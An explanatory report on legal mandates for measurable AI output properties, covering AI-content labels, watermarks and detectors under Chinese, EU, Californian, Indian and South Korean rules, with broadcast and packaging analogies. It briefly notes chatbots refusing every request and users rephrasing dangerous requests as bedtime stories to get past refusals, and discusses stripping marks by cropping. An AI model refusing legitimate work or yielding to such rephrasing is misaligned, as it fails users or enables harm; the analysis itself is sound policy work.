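# Mandating measurable technical properties of AI outputs

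## What is a rule about measurable output properties?

Since September 1, 2025, China has required the notice telling viewers that an image came from AI to have lettering at least 5% as high as the length of the image's shortest side. The requirement comes from a mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). It is an unusually clear example of an output mandate, a legal rule that an AI system's outputs must have a stated, measurable property. Governments worried about deepfakes, scams or dangerous advice can regulate how a company builds its AI system or, through an output mandate, what the system produces. The required property might be a hidden signal in a picture, a caption on a video, or a refusal when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon.

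### The parts of an output mandate

If a label's letters must be at least 5% as high as the length of a picture's shortest side, a picture 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 high needs letters at least 51.2 pixels high. A label with 52-pixel letters passes and one with 50-pixel letters fails. To apply and enforce such a rule, a regulator needs a property, a measuring procedure, a threshold, test conditions, a tester and a sanction.

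The property here is a visible text label. It must contain "AI" or the Chinese for artificial intelligence, plus a word meaning generated or synthesized, and it must sit at an edge or corner of the picture. The measuring procedure is to divide the height of the letters by the length of the picture's shortest side, and the threshold is 5%. For round and irregular images, the shortest side is that of the rectangle enclosing them.

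Test conditions are the circumstances in which the measurement counts. They matter little for a still image and more for video, where the label must appear in the opening frame and last at least two seconds at normal playback speed. Badly chosen conditions can leave out the people most at risk. American regulators first tested car air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed later killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this case in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review.

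The Chinese standard does not specify who tests for compliance or what the penalties are. The regulation it serves, the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in English in the AGORA database of AI laws, assigns enforcement to the authorities for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting, acting under other laws. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has done some of the testing itself. Its inspections found labeling failures in three ByteDance products, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The regulator issued warnings and penalized those responsible, according to Reuters, but gave no details. In September 2026, a regulator ordered a Sichuan company's mini-program (a small app that runs inside WeChat) taken offline. The violations included missing labels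 and a missing security assessment, according to HexCode (2026) in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, so it is hard to tell how much of the penalty was for the labels.

### Design, performance and management

One common way to sort regulations is by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three stages, which are planning, acting and output. A design standard, which they call technology-based regulation, prescribes a technique at the acting stage. A performance standard prescribes a result at the output stage and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to maintain a process for controlling the risk, which usually means identifying hazards, adopting procedures against them and checking that the procedures work.

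A limit on a car's exhaust emissions is the textbook example of a performance standard. The automaker can meet the limit by adjusting the fuel mixture, making the car smaller or fitting a pollution control device. A rule requiring one particular device would be a design standard. Food safety provides an example of management-based regulation. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that was of little use against microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to work out for themselves where in their plants contamination could arise, set limits at those points, and record what they did when something exceeded a limit.

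Coglianese and Lazer argue that the kind of rule that suits a problem depends on what the government can find out and how similar the firms are. Performance standards need an outcome, or a good proxy for it, that officials can measure cheaply. Design standards need firms that operate in similar ways with technology that changes slowly. The theoretical case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds, and some scholars think this is true of AI.

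The 5% rule is hard to classify. It resembles a performance standard because an inspector measures the finished image, regardless of which software drew the letters. But the label is meant to inform people, and Coglianese and Lazer count precise labeling requirements as a mandate of means when disclosure has that purpose. The corresponding result would be that viewers know the picture is synthetic, which an inspector cannot determine by measuring the label.

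*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) distinguishes performance rules by, among other things, how specific the required outcome is and how close it is to the regulator's actual goal. China's 5% requirement is very specific but some distance from the goal. The European Union's AI Act is less specific. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*, it requires providers (the firms that supply AI systems) to ensure that synthetic outputs carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. Detectability is a useful outcome, but the requirement doesn't specify how often detection must succeed.

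Countries can also combine these kinds of rules. China has both its mandatory standard and an industry-association standard, from the China Federation of Electronics and Information Industry (2025), on how companies should organize and manage their labeling.

### Marks, labels and refusals

The properties that lawmakers have required, or might require, fall into three groups. The first is a provenance mark, which is machine-readable information saying that AI made or altered the content. It may be signed metadata, a record attached to a file with a cryptographic signature so that changes to the record can be noticed. Or it may be a watermark, an imperceptible signal in the content's pixels, sound samples or choice of words. Google puts a watermark called SynthID into material from its own AI programs. Users can check a picture for it in the Gemini chatbot, the Chrome browser or Google Search,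 according to EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. The check uses a detector, software that reports whether content carries a given mark.

A visible label is a visual or audible notice that content is AI-made or that a person is talking to an AI. A common example is the small tag that a social network shows with a post. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) tracks how and when the major platforms add these tags.

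Refusals are a different sort of property because they govern what a system may produce at all. For example, when someone asks a chatbot for ways to hurt themselves, it might decline and give the number of a crisis line. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) present this as a risk specified well enough that a regulation might conceivably prescribe the reply, though they doubt that AI regulation as a whole can rely on such prescriptions. The obvious measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests warranting refusal that a system refuses. This is a poor measure on its own, because a chatbot that refuses every request scores 100%. A sensible rule would also consider the wrongful refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses.

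### Why regulators like output mandates

An inspector, a journalist or a competitor can measure the letters on a picture without seeing the model's parameters, its training data or the company's code. Testing by outsiders has been valuable elsewhere. Regulators caught Volkswagen's diesel cars exceeding emissions limits only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of them on the road.

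The other attraction is that firms can choose how to comply. They know their products better than any regulator does, and a single compulsory solution will be expensive for some of them and ineffective for others. American presidents of both parties have found this persuasive. The Regulatory Review notes that Bill Clinton directed agencies to specify performance objectives where they could, that George W. Bush's regulatory office called performance standards "generally superior," and that Barack Obama affirmed the preference. The argument is stronger for AI because the techniques change so fast. A law that named one watermarking algorithm would soon need amending, but if the law required detectable marks, companies could switch to a better algorithm when one appeared.

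This also has a political side. Mantzarlis describes a "grand bargain" in which developers remain more or less free to build general-purpose tools and in return invest in helping people recognize synthetic content. The Chinese case for labeling strikes a similar balance. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* cites Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, who describes the aim as curbing false and harmful information as far as possible without affecting the user experience, and making content easier to trace.

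Coglianese thinks the enthusiasm for performance standards exceeds the evidence for them. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), he calls their superiority "largely theoretical, even conjectural." Their advantages depend on whether someone can monitor the result and whether it is the result society wanted.

### Verifiability, robustness and gaming

A property is verifiable if an outsider can establish, at acceptable cost and error, that it is present. The size of a label is easy to verify. A missing label is harder to interpret, because an unlabeled picture may be a violation or just a photograph. Inspectors can avoid this problem by generating pictures on the service themselves, if they know the service exists. They need a detector to check for invisible marks, and detectors make mistakes. One measure of those mistakes is the false positive rate, the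 share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked.

A property is robust if it survives ordinary handling and deliberate attack. A single crop removes a label in the corner of an image. China addresses this partly through law. The Labeling Measures, in AGORA's copy, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to provide tools for doing so. The ban may deter people whom the Chinese authorities can reach, but it doesn't make labels harder to crop out.

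Gaming a rule means passing its test while defeating its purpose. Suppose an app prints its label at exactly the required height, but in pale letters over a bright sky. The label passes the 5% test, but hardly anyone notices it. The Standardization Administration of China requires both the font and the color of labels on text to be clearly legible, but for images its standard mentions only the font. A regulator could still object, because the Labeling Measures separately require "conspicuous" labels. The regulator and the company would then be arguing about what counts as conspicuous, and numerical rules are supposed to prevent that sort of argument.

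Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, applies here. Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a reliable measure.

The Regulatory Review essay separates outright fraud from what Coglianese calls "teaching to the test," where a firm stays within the letter of the law and optimizes for its own interests. He also describes a failure in which the firms may have done nothing wrong. American regulators once required medicine containers to be child-resistant. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled to open the containers too, and many who succeeded left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The regulators took years to adopt a standard that also covered adult access. Pairing the refusal rate with the wrongful refusal rate follows the same reasoning.

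### Why generative models are hard to test

A single test of a generative model is a much weaker guide to its later behavior than a crash test of one car is to the next car off the line, partly because the model's outputs vary between runs. A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from weighted options, so it may refuse a request once and grant the identical request a minute later. Testers therefore have to repeat each test, and their results are estimates.

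Suppose a chatbot answers 1% of the requests it should refuse. The chance that it refuses all of *n* independent test requests is 0.99 to the power *n*, so it would pass a test of 100 requests 37% of the time and a test of 300 about 5% of the time. If users make a million such requests, the same 1% produces 10,000 dangerous answers. The problem is most serious for refusals, whereas a visible label that ordinary software adds after the model has finished need not vary at all.

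The range of inputs is also unbounded. Coglianese and Crum contrast generative AI with an AI-assisted braking system, which can reasonably face the same standard test as any other brakes. Nobody can draw up an equivalent test for a model whose uses depend mainly on what users think to ask. They argue that the outputs of concern can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. A model may refuse a thousand dangerous requests in testing, but a user may then phrase a new one as a bedtime story. The test results help predict the model's response only to the extent that the new request resembles the tested ones, and there is no agreed way to measure that resemblance.

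Where a rule measures an output matters a great deal, because a deceptive picture does most of its damage after it leaves the service that made it, when people have taken screenshots, cropped it, sent it through messaging apps and reposted it. The Chinese rules place one check at the point of download, where exported files must carry a visible label. The Sichuan mini-program failed that check, among others. But users can ask for a copy without a visible label, and according to AGORA's text, the service may supply one if it spells out the user's own labeling duties in its user agreement and keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. Whether the public sees a label on that copy depends on the person who posts it and the platform that hosts it.

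## What do present laws require of marks and labels?

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider that supplies an AI system and the deployer that publishes with it. Article 50(2) requires providers to put provenance marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Article 50(4) requires deployers to put visible labels on deepfakes, and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Someone who posts a fake video for fun, as a private person, is not a deployer and need not label it, so the provider's mark is the only sign of origin that Article 50 requires in that case.

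The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers AI-made or altered images, sound and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's guide *EU AI Act* (2026), this can include an advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is, or a film that uses AI to make an actor look younger. Artists and satirists can disclose a deepfake less obtrusively, for instance in the credits. Publishers need not label AI-generated text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

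The Act requires providers to use marking techniques that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible." Providers may also take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements. A provider whose watermark disappears when someone crops a picture has therefore not necessarily broken the law. That depends on whether a more robust watermark was available at a reasonable cost.

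### Dates, exemptions and fines in the EU

Both duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. Deployers got no extra time and had to label their deepfakes from August, regardless of how old their software was.

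The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, as Faegre Drinker summarizes them, exempt images, audio and video generated before August 2 from marking. For text on matters of public interest, the requirement depends on the publication date instead, so an article generated in July needed a label if it was published in August without human review.

The guidelines also exempt "standard editing" from marking, including spellchecking, grammar correction and, in the final version, translation. A news site's AI translation of a French article needs no mark, but an AI summary of the same article does. Providers can also omit marks in closed industrial or business settings if they have safeguards against foreseeable misuse. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved the guidelines' content on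 July 20 but postponed formal adoption until they existed in every EU language. They apply only from adoption, so they did not yet apply when the rules took effect. Even after adoption they are not binding, though regulators will rely on them.

The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and mid-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The rules apply to companies anywhere in the world if the output is meant to be used in the EU, and open-source systems are not exempt.

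### The EU code of practice

The four adjectives give engineers little detail to work from. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* supplied much of what was missing on June 10, 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, appointed six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, to lead the drafting with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments.

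Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission, a company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them case by case. Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission has indicated authorities are likely to examine those companies more closely, with more frequent requests for information and for detailed comparisons between their methods and the code's. Authorities can still investigate what signatories have done.

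By November 18, 2026, 266 organizations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe and Midjourney had not signed, nor had the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Adobe's absence is surprising because it helped found the leading standard for signed metadata. Article 50 still binds the companies that had not signed for whatever they offer in Europe, and they may well be marking their content already.

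#### Two layers of marking

Signatories must mark most content twice, with signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata records whether AI generated or altered the content, with a time stamp where possible. They need both because the two marks fail in different ways. A valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from, but the metadata is attached to the file, so a screenshot loses it. A watermark may survive the screenshot because it is in the pixels, but a detector has to infer its presence and can be wrong.

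Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that for most content no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. A company that thinks it has found one can use it alone if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well. A product that keeps its output in a closed environment, with technical barriers to export, also needs only one technique. Companies may keep logs or digital fingerprints of their systems' output to look up suspicious files later, but these can't replace the marks.

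Signatories must also help protect other companies' marks. If a user uploads a picture with metadata for an AI system to edit, the system's provider must make its best efforts to preserve that metadata. The provider's terms of use must forbid removing or tampering with metadata, and the provider may not sell or promote tools for getting around the marks.

Free-form text, such as a paragraph copied from a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark in the choice of words is enough. Text inside a PDF or a Word document needs both a watermark and metadata. Web pages are harder to classify, because the code's glossary lists HTML files as an example of text that can carry metadata and text shown on a website as an example of text that cannot.

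Free-form text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose the limit because current techniques cannot watermark shorter text with even basic reliability, and they expect it to fall as the techniques improve. For now, the limit exempts much of the text that people worry about, including fake product reviews, scam text messages and most social media posts.

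#### Free detectors

Signatories must make detectors available free of charge, because a mark is only useful to people who can read it. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of the detector if it is expensive to run, but they may never charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. The detector must report whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else, as far as technically feasible. Users can download a signed copy of the result, which would help a journalist later prove what the detector reported. The provider must delete the uploaded file immediately after the check.

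Companies can restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable and the detectors' results may mislead. A school or university teacher could ask for access as an expert, but a parent who wonders whether a letter is genuine might not get it.

Even when detectors are free, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try Google's, then OpenAI's, then everyone else's, because a watermark detector generally recognizes only one kind of watermark. Signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make this easier. They can build a shared detector with other companies, or answer queries through a common interface, which would let one website consult many detectors. They can also add a "signpost" to the content, a publicly readable signal that shows which detector to use. The code accepts any other solution that works comparably well. Common standards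 already exist for signed metadata, and signatories had to adopt them from the start.

#### Low error rates, with no threshold

The code contains several numbers, including the two layers, the 200 tokens and the million users, but none of them specifies how well a mark must work. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, some carrying their own marks and some not, but the code sets no maximum rate. A supplier could describe a false positive rate of either 1% or one in a million as low. If a newspaper checked 10,000 genuine photographs, a detector with the first rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and a detector with the second would probably flag none.

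It isn't entirely clear which errors count. The glossary defines the error rate as the chance that a detector wrongly classifies content as AI-generated. Taken literally, this covers false positives but not marks that the detector misses. The commitment itself is broader, because signatories must also measure how accurately the detector finds marks in unaltered content.

Bontcheva and colleagues write that marks should survive compression, screenshots, cropping, mirroring, changes of format, printing and scanning, and being filmed from a screen. Text watermarks should survive paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content. But their code doesn't specify how severe a test should be or what share of marks must survive. A cropping test, for example, could trim the edge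 off a picture or remove everything but one face. The whole commitment applies only as far as is technically feasible, and signatories may test against their own benchmarks until the AI Office endorses common ones.

The code deliberately sets no numerical measure of effectiveness. It treats marking as effective when people can access and understand the detection results, so assessing this requires asking users rather than measuring files.

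#### Visible labels

Deployers who sign the code must use a label whose main element is the capital letters "AI", of equal height, unless national language law requires something else. The EU provides free icons. The label can be any size and style as long as people can read and recognize it. It must appear at the start of a video, again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. It must stay up long enough for people to notice it in normal viewing, but the code sets no minimum in seconds. Audio deepfakes need a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, or another sound if the deployer takes steps to teach the audience what it means.

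### China's labels and metadata

Chinese law is more exact. As well as the 5% rule for lettering and the two-second rule for video, the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 has rules for sound. A service can label audio with either a spoken notice or a rhythm. The notice must be read at a normal speaking rate of roughly 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. A faster one could be hard to follow. The rhythm is short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI", according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard in full. The rhythm must be clear, but the standard doesn't fix its length, pitch or volume.

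Every generated file must also carry metadata that a program can check instantly, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field holds a value of 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if someone suspects it is. It also holds the name or code of the service that made the file and a unique reference number, with room for the same details about the platform that distributes it.

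The Chinese metadata is easier to tamper with than the record that the EU code requires, because signing is optional. The standard reserves a space for data that protects the label's integrity, but a company can leave it unused, and then anyone with a metadata editor could change the values without leaving evidence. Watermarks are optional too. AGORA's copy of the Labeling Measures encourages them, and the standard permits but expressly does not require them.

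The EU code merely encourages platforms to preserve metadata, but in China a platform must check the metadata of what its users post. Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, describes three outcomes. If the platform finds the AI field, it labels the post as AI-generated. If the field is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a field nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected of being AI-generated. In each case it adds its finding to the metadata, along with its name or code and a reference number. A screenshot that has lost its metadata can therefore still be labeled if the original visible label is intact or the platform can recognize the image as AI-generated.

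The duties also apply to ordinary users and app stores, which Article 50 does not cover. Users must declare the AI-generated content they post. App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and, if so, check their labeling materials.

### California, India and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It requires them to put hidden provenance marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. The mark must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The companies must also offer users the option of a visible label and provide a free public detector for content from their own systems.

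Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in 2024 with a starting date of January 1, 2026. A second law, AB 853, moved the date to August 2, 2026, to match the EU's, and added duties for other businesses. From January 1, 2027, social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data in what people post and show users that it is available. They may not knowingly remove it. Makers of cameras, phones and recorders must let users embed a record of origin in what they capture, starting with devices first produced for sale in California from 2028. A photographer could then show that a picture is real, instead of leaving others to look for proof that it is fake. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

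In October 2025, India's government proposed that visible labels on synthetic content cover at least 10% of the picture, and that audio carry a notice during the first 10% of its length. The final rules, which took effect on February 20, 2026, dropped both figures and instead require labels to be prominent and easily noticeable. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them and embed permanent metadata or a similar mark with a unique identifier, to the extent technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content, take technical measures to verify the answers, and label the content. A platform that fails in these duties risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post, which could cost it far more than a fine.

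South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a product or service uses it, and must label the output as AI-generated. For ordinary output, such as a cartoon, a machine-readable mark can be enough if the company also notifies the user. Realistic deepfakes need a notice that people can clearly perceive. The duties fall on companies that provide AI products and services, so someone who only uses an AI tool to make a film need not label it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year.

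| Required property | Number | Who must act | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: provenance mark and detector | Two layers under the code, and no mark on free-form text below 200 tokens; no maximum error rate | Providers | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: visible label | None | Deployers of deepfakes and some public-interest text | August 2, 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
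| China: visible or audible label | Letters 5% of the shortest side; two seconds in video | AI services, platforms and users | September 1, 2025 | Set by other laws |
| China: metadata | Values of 1, 2 or 3 in the "AIGC" field | AI services and platforms | September 1, 2025 | Set by other laws |
| California: provenance mark and detector | None for performance | Providers with over a million monthly users | August 2, 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
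| California: display of provenance data | None for performance | Platforms with over two million monthly users | January 1, 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| California: record of origin in captured content | None | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | January 1, 2028 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| India: label and metadata | None; the draft had 10% | AI services and platforms | February 20, 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
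| South Korea: notice and label | None | Companies offering generative AI | January 22, 2026 | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |

### Exact numbers or robust marks

China's rules set numbers for properties that are easy to measure, such as letter height, and leave robustness optional, while the EU requires robustness without setting a number for it. Suppose someone generates a portrait, crops out the corner with the label and sends the picture through an app that strips metadata. The service that made the portrait has still met the Chinese requirements, because the letters were the right height and the metadata was in place when the file left the service. The person who cropped it may have broken the ban on malicious removal, but the standard didn't require the service to add a mark that would survive these changes.

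If the service had signed the EU code, the picture should still contain a watermark, because the code lists cropping and compression among the things a mark should withstand. If the watermark is gone, a regulator could open a case against the provider. The regulator would then have to decide how much cropping is reasonable, how often a watermark may fail, and whether a better one was feasible at an acceptable cost, and the provider could dispute each point. An inspector in China who finds letters that are 3% of the picture's shortest side would not have to make these judgments.

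The Chinese approach makes sense for a government that wants companies to comply quickly and wants to check that they have. But it ensures only that the label is present when the file leaves the service, and people who mean to deceive will start by removing it. The EU's requirement is much closer to what matters, which is whether the mark is still there when somebody needs it.

There were also good reasons not to set a numerical minimum for robustness in June 2026. A minimum suited to images might have been impossible to meet for text, and one low enough for text would have been too lenient for image generators. Faegre Drinker notes that robust techniques remain limited, particularly for text, and that cost alone will not excuse a provider from marking. Individual authorities will at first determine how strict the rule is in practice, so one country might accept a watermark that another rejects.

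A threshold could still be introduced later. The AI Office can endorse common benchmarks once they exist and will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

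## Which broadcast and product standards worked?

Regulators set numerical limits for television pictures and medicine bottles long before the EU's drafters declined to set one for watermarks. Some of those standards largely achieved their aim, although the evidence is much better for some than others. Two of them needed revision because the original test missed part of the problem.

### Flashing images on television

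About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or certain patterns can trigger seizures. In 1997, an episode of the Pokémon cartoon in Japan alternated red and blue 12 times a second, and 685 children sought medical attention (Jordan and Vanderheiden, *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, 2024). Britain's television regulator had already issued the country's first limits on flashing in November 1994. A later version appears in *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017), from its successor, Ofcom.

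The limits are precise enough for a computer to check. A flash is a rise in screen brightness followed by a fall, or the reverse, of at least 20 candelas per square metre, a tenth of the brightness the guidance assumes for pure white. Broadcasters may not show more than three flashes in any second if the flashing covers more than a quarter of the screen. Changes to or from saturated red count as flashes regardless of brightness, and separate limits apply to bold stripes. The Pokémon sequence flashed at well above the permitted rate.

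The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, recommends almost the same limits worldwide. Newer televisions complicated the definition because they can be several times brighter, and a change of 20 candelas per square metre is less noticeable when the picture is already very bright. ITU's *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023) keeps the old 20-candela rule when the darker image is below 160 candelas per square metre. Above that, a change counts if (H − L)/(H + L) exceeds 1/17, where H is the brightness of the lighter image and L that of the darker one. This is an increase of more than 12.5%. The two rules agree at 160 candelas, where 12.5% is exactly 20.

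The numerical limits on flashing are not strictly binding. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code (2019) requires television companies to "take precautions to maintain a low level of risk" to viewers with photosensitive epilepsy. A company may depart from the numerical guidance if following it is not reasonably practicable and the flashing is editorially justified, but it must then warn viewers. The ITU's version is only a recommendation.

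Advertisers have less room for argument, because their commercials go through an automatic check before transmission. Clearcast, which clears advertisements for Britain's commercial broadcasters, stops any video that fails, according to its *Flash Checklist (PSE)*. The advertiser can then edit the video and upload it again. Live television is harder to control. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a performance on the talent show The Voice in which the stage lighting produced about 20 flashes in just over 3.5 seconds, nearly twice the permitted rate. Ofcom received one complaint about it.

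Passing the test doesn't make a video safe for everyone. The phone company O2 told the Epilepsy Society that some viewers had raised concerns with it about one of its advertisements, even though the advertisement had passed. Ofcom warns in its guidance that flashing for more than five seconds might be a risk even within the limits, because nobody knows how the danger accumulates.

The ITU expects the limits to give "a high degree of protection for the overwhelming majority" of photosensitive people. This is a medical judgment rather than a count of seizures avoided, but it is plausible because the limits restrict the stimulus that triggers the seizures. A broadcaster that meets them has removed most of the hazard, whatever its reasons for complying.

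### Loud advertisements

The US Congress passed the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act in 2010, after years of complaints from viewers. The Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, to make an existing industry standard compulsory. Since December 13, 2012, the average loudness of a commercial on broadcast, cable or satellite television has not been allowed to exceed that of the programming around it. Stations measure this with BS.1770, an International Telecommunication Union algorithm that averages the sound in all channels over the length of the commercial and produces a single number.

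Advertisers can exploit a loudness limit based on the average over a whole commercial. If half of a 30-second commercial is silent, the average sound power halves and the reading drops by about 3 decibels, so the advertiser can make the other half 3 decibels louder and still pass. In March 2011 the ITU added a "gate" to the algorithm, which makes the meter ignore silence, as TVBEurope explains, so it measures only the half of the commercial that people can hear.

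The repair took more than four years to reach American law. The industry body responsible for the standard adopted the gate in March 2013, and the FCC made it mandatory from June 4, 2015. According to the FCC's *Implementation of the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act* (2014), the change seemed designed to stop advertisers from using silent passages to offset excessively loud ones. The Act requires the FCC to adopt any successor to the industry standard, so the agency only had to decide when. The delay would probably have been longer if Congress had written the algorithm into the statute. Most stations could comply with a fairly cheap software upgrade.

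The gate did not deal with loud openings. An advertiser could give the first five seconds of a 30-second commercial four times the permitted average power, which is 6 decibels louder, and the other 25 seconds 40% of that average. The commercial would be exactly at the limit, but viewers would still turn the volume down. In *Updates to the Commission’s Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2025), the FCC cited anecdotal reports suggesting that some advertisers do something like this, and asked whether the standard should use something other than a simple average. The Hearing Loss Association of America told the FCC that such openings can be jarring even when the commercial complies, according to Communications Daily's *Industry Groups Say FCC Can't Tighten CALM Act Rules* (2025).

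Complaints dropped significantly in the first years of the rules, and the FCC took this as a sign of real effort by the industry. The FCC received about 750 complaints in 2022, 825 in 2023 and at least 1,700 in 2024. These figures cover only the television services that the Act regulates. The FCC also receives a growing number of complaints about streaming services, which its loudness rules don't cover.

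The rise is hard to interpret because complaints depend on how annoyed people are and whether they know where to complain. The broadcasters' trade association has also asked the FCC for records showing how many of the complaints concern broadcast stations. Measuring the commercials would give better evidence, but the FCC's enforcement also depends on complaints. When it notices a pattern in them, it notifies the station or cable company, which has 30 days to check 24 hours of its own programming. The rules probably reduced the problem, since complaints fell when the rules were introduced, but advertisers still have a reason to keep looking for gaps in the measure.

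### Child-resistant packaging

American regulators test medicine bottles for the outcome they want by handing them to children. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015), a tester gives a pair of children, aged about three and a half to four and a quarter, identical closed packages in a familiar place such as their nursery school and says, "Please try to open this for me." After five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how it works. The tester then tells the children they can use their teeth and gives them five more minutes.

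CPSC's *Poison prevention packaging standards* (2015) requires that at least 85% of the children on a test panel fail to open the package before a demonstration, and that at least 80% still have failed by the end of the test. On a second panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70, at least 90% must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. A package that no one could open would therefore pass the child test but fail the adult test. China sets a similar pair of thresholds for chatbot refusals.

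The number of children tested depends on the results. Testers start with 50. The package passes if no more than three children open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. It fails if at least 11 open it in the first five minutes or at least 15 in the full ten. If the result falls in between, testers add another 50 children, up to a total of 200. With 200 children, the limits are 30 openings in the first five minutes (15%) and 40 in the full ten (20%).

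The limits are stricter for the first 50 children because a bad package can pass by chance when the group is small. Suppose a fifth of all children could open a package within five minutes. If the limit for 50 children were seven, just under 15%, the package would have a 19% chance of meeting it. With a limit of three, the chance would be about 0.6%. Regulators could test chatbot refusals and watermark detectors the same way, asking for a wide margin from a small sample and more data when the result is close.

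The adult test originally used a panel of people aged 18 to 45, who have less trouble with stiff caps than many of the people who take the most medicine. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with the older panel. The EPA, the American environmental agency, has similar packaging rules for pesticides and agreed that more people would buy child-resistant packages and use them properly if they were easier to open. Adults had left aspirin bottles open because the caps frustrated them. The panel still excludes adults with an illness or disability that would interfere with the test, so a cap can pass even if someone with severe arthritis can't open it.

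The CPSC's staff credit the packaging law and its regulations with saving more than 900 children since the early 1970s, according to *Chasing red herrings*, a study of whether visual distractions can slow children down further. A review, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, reports that fatal medicine poisonings among children under five fell by nearly 45% after the packaging was introduced, but that more than half of child poisoning cases still involve substances kept in compliant packages. Congress defined the packaging as significantly difficult for young children to open, and expressly did not require that it keep out every child. In practice, the packages slow children down, which gives adults more time to notice.

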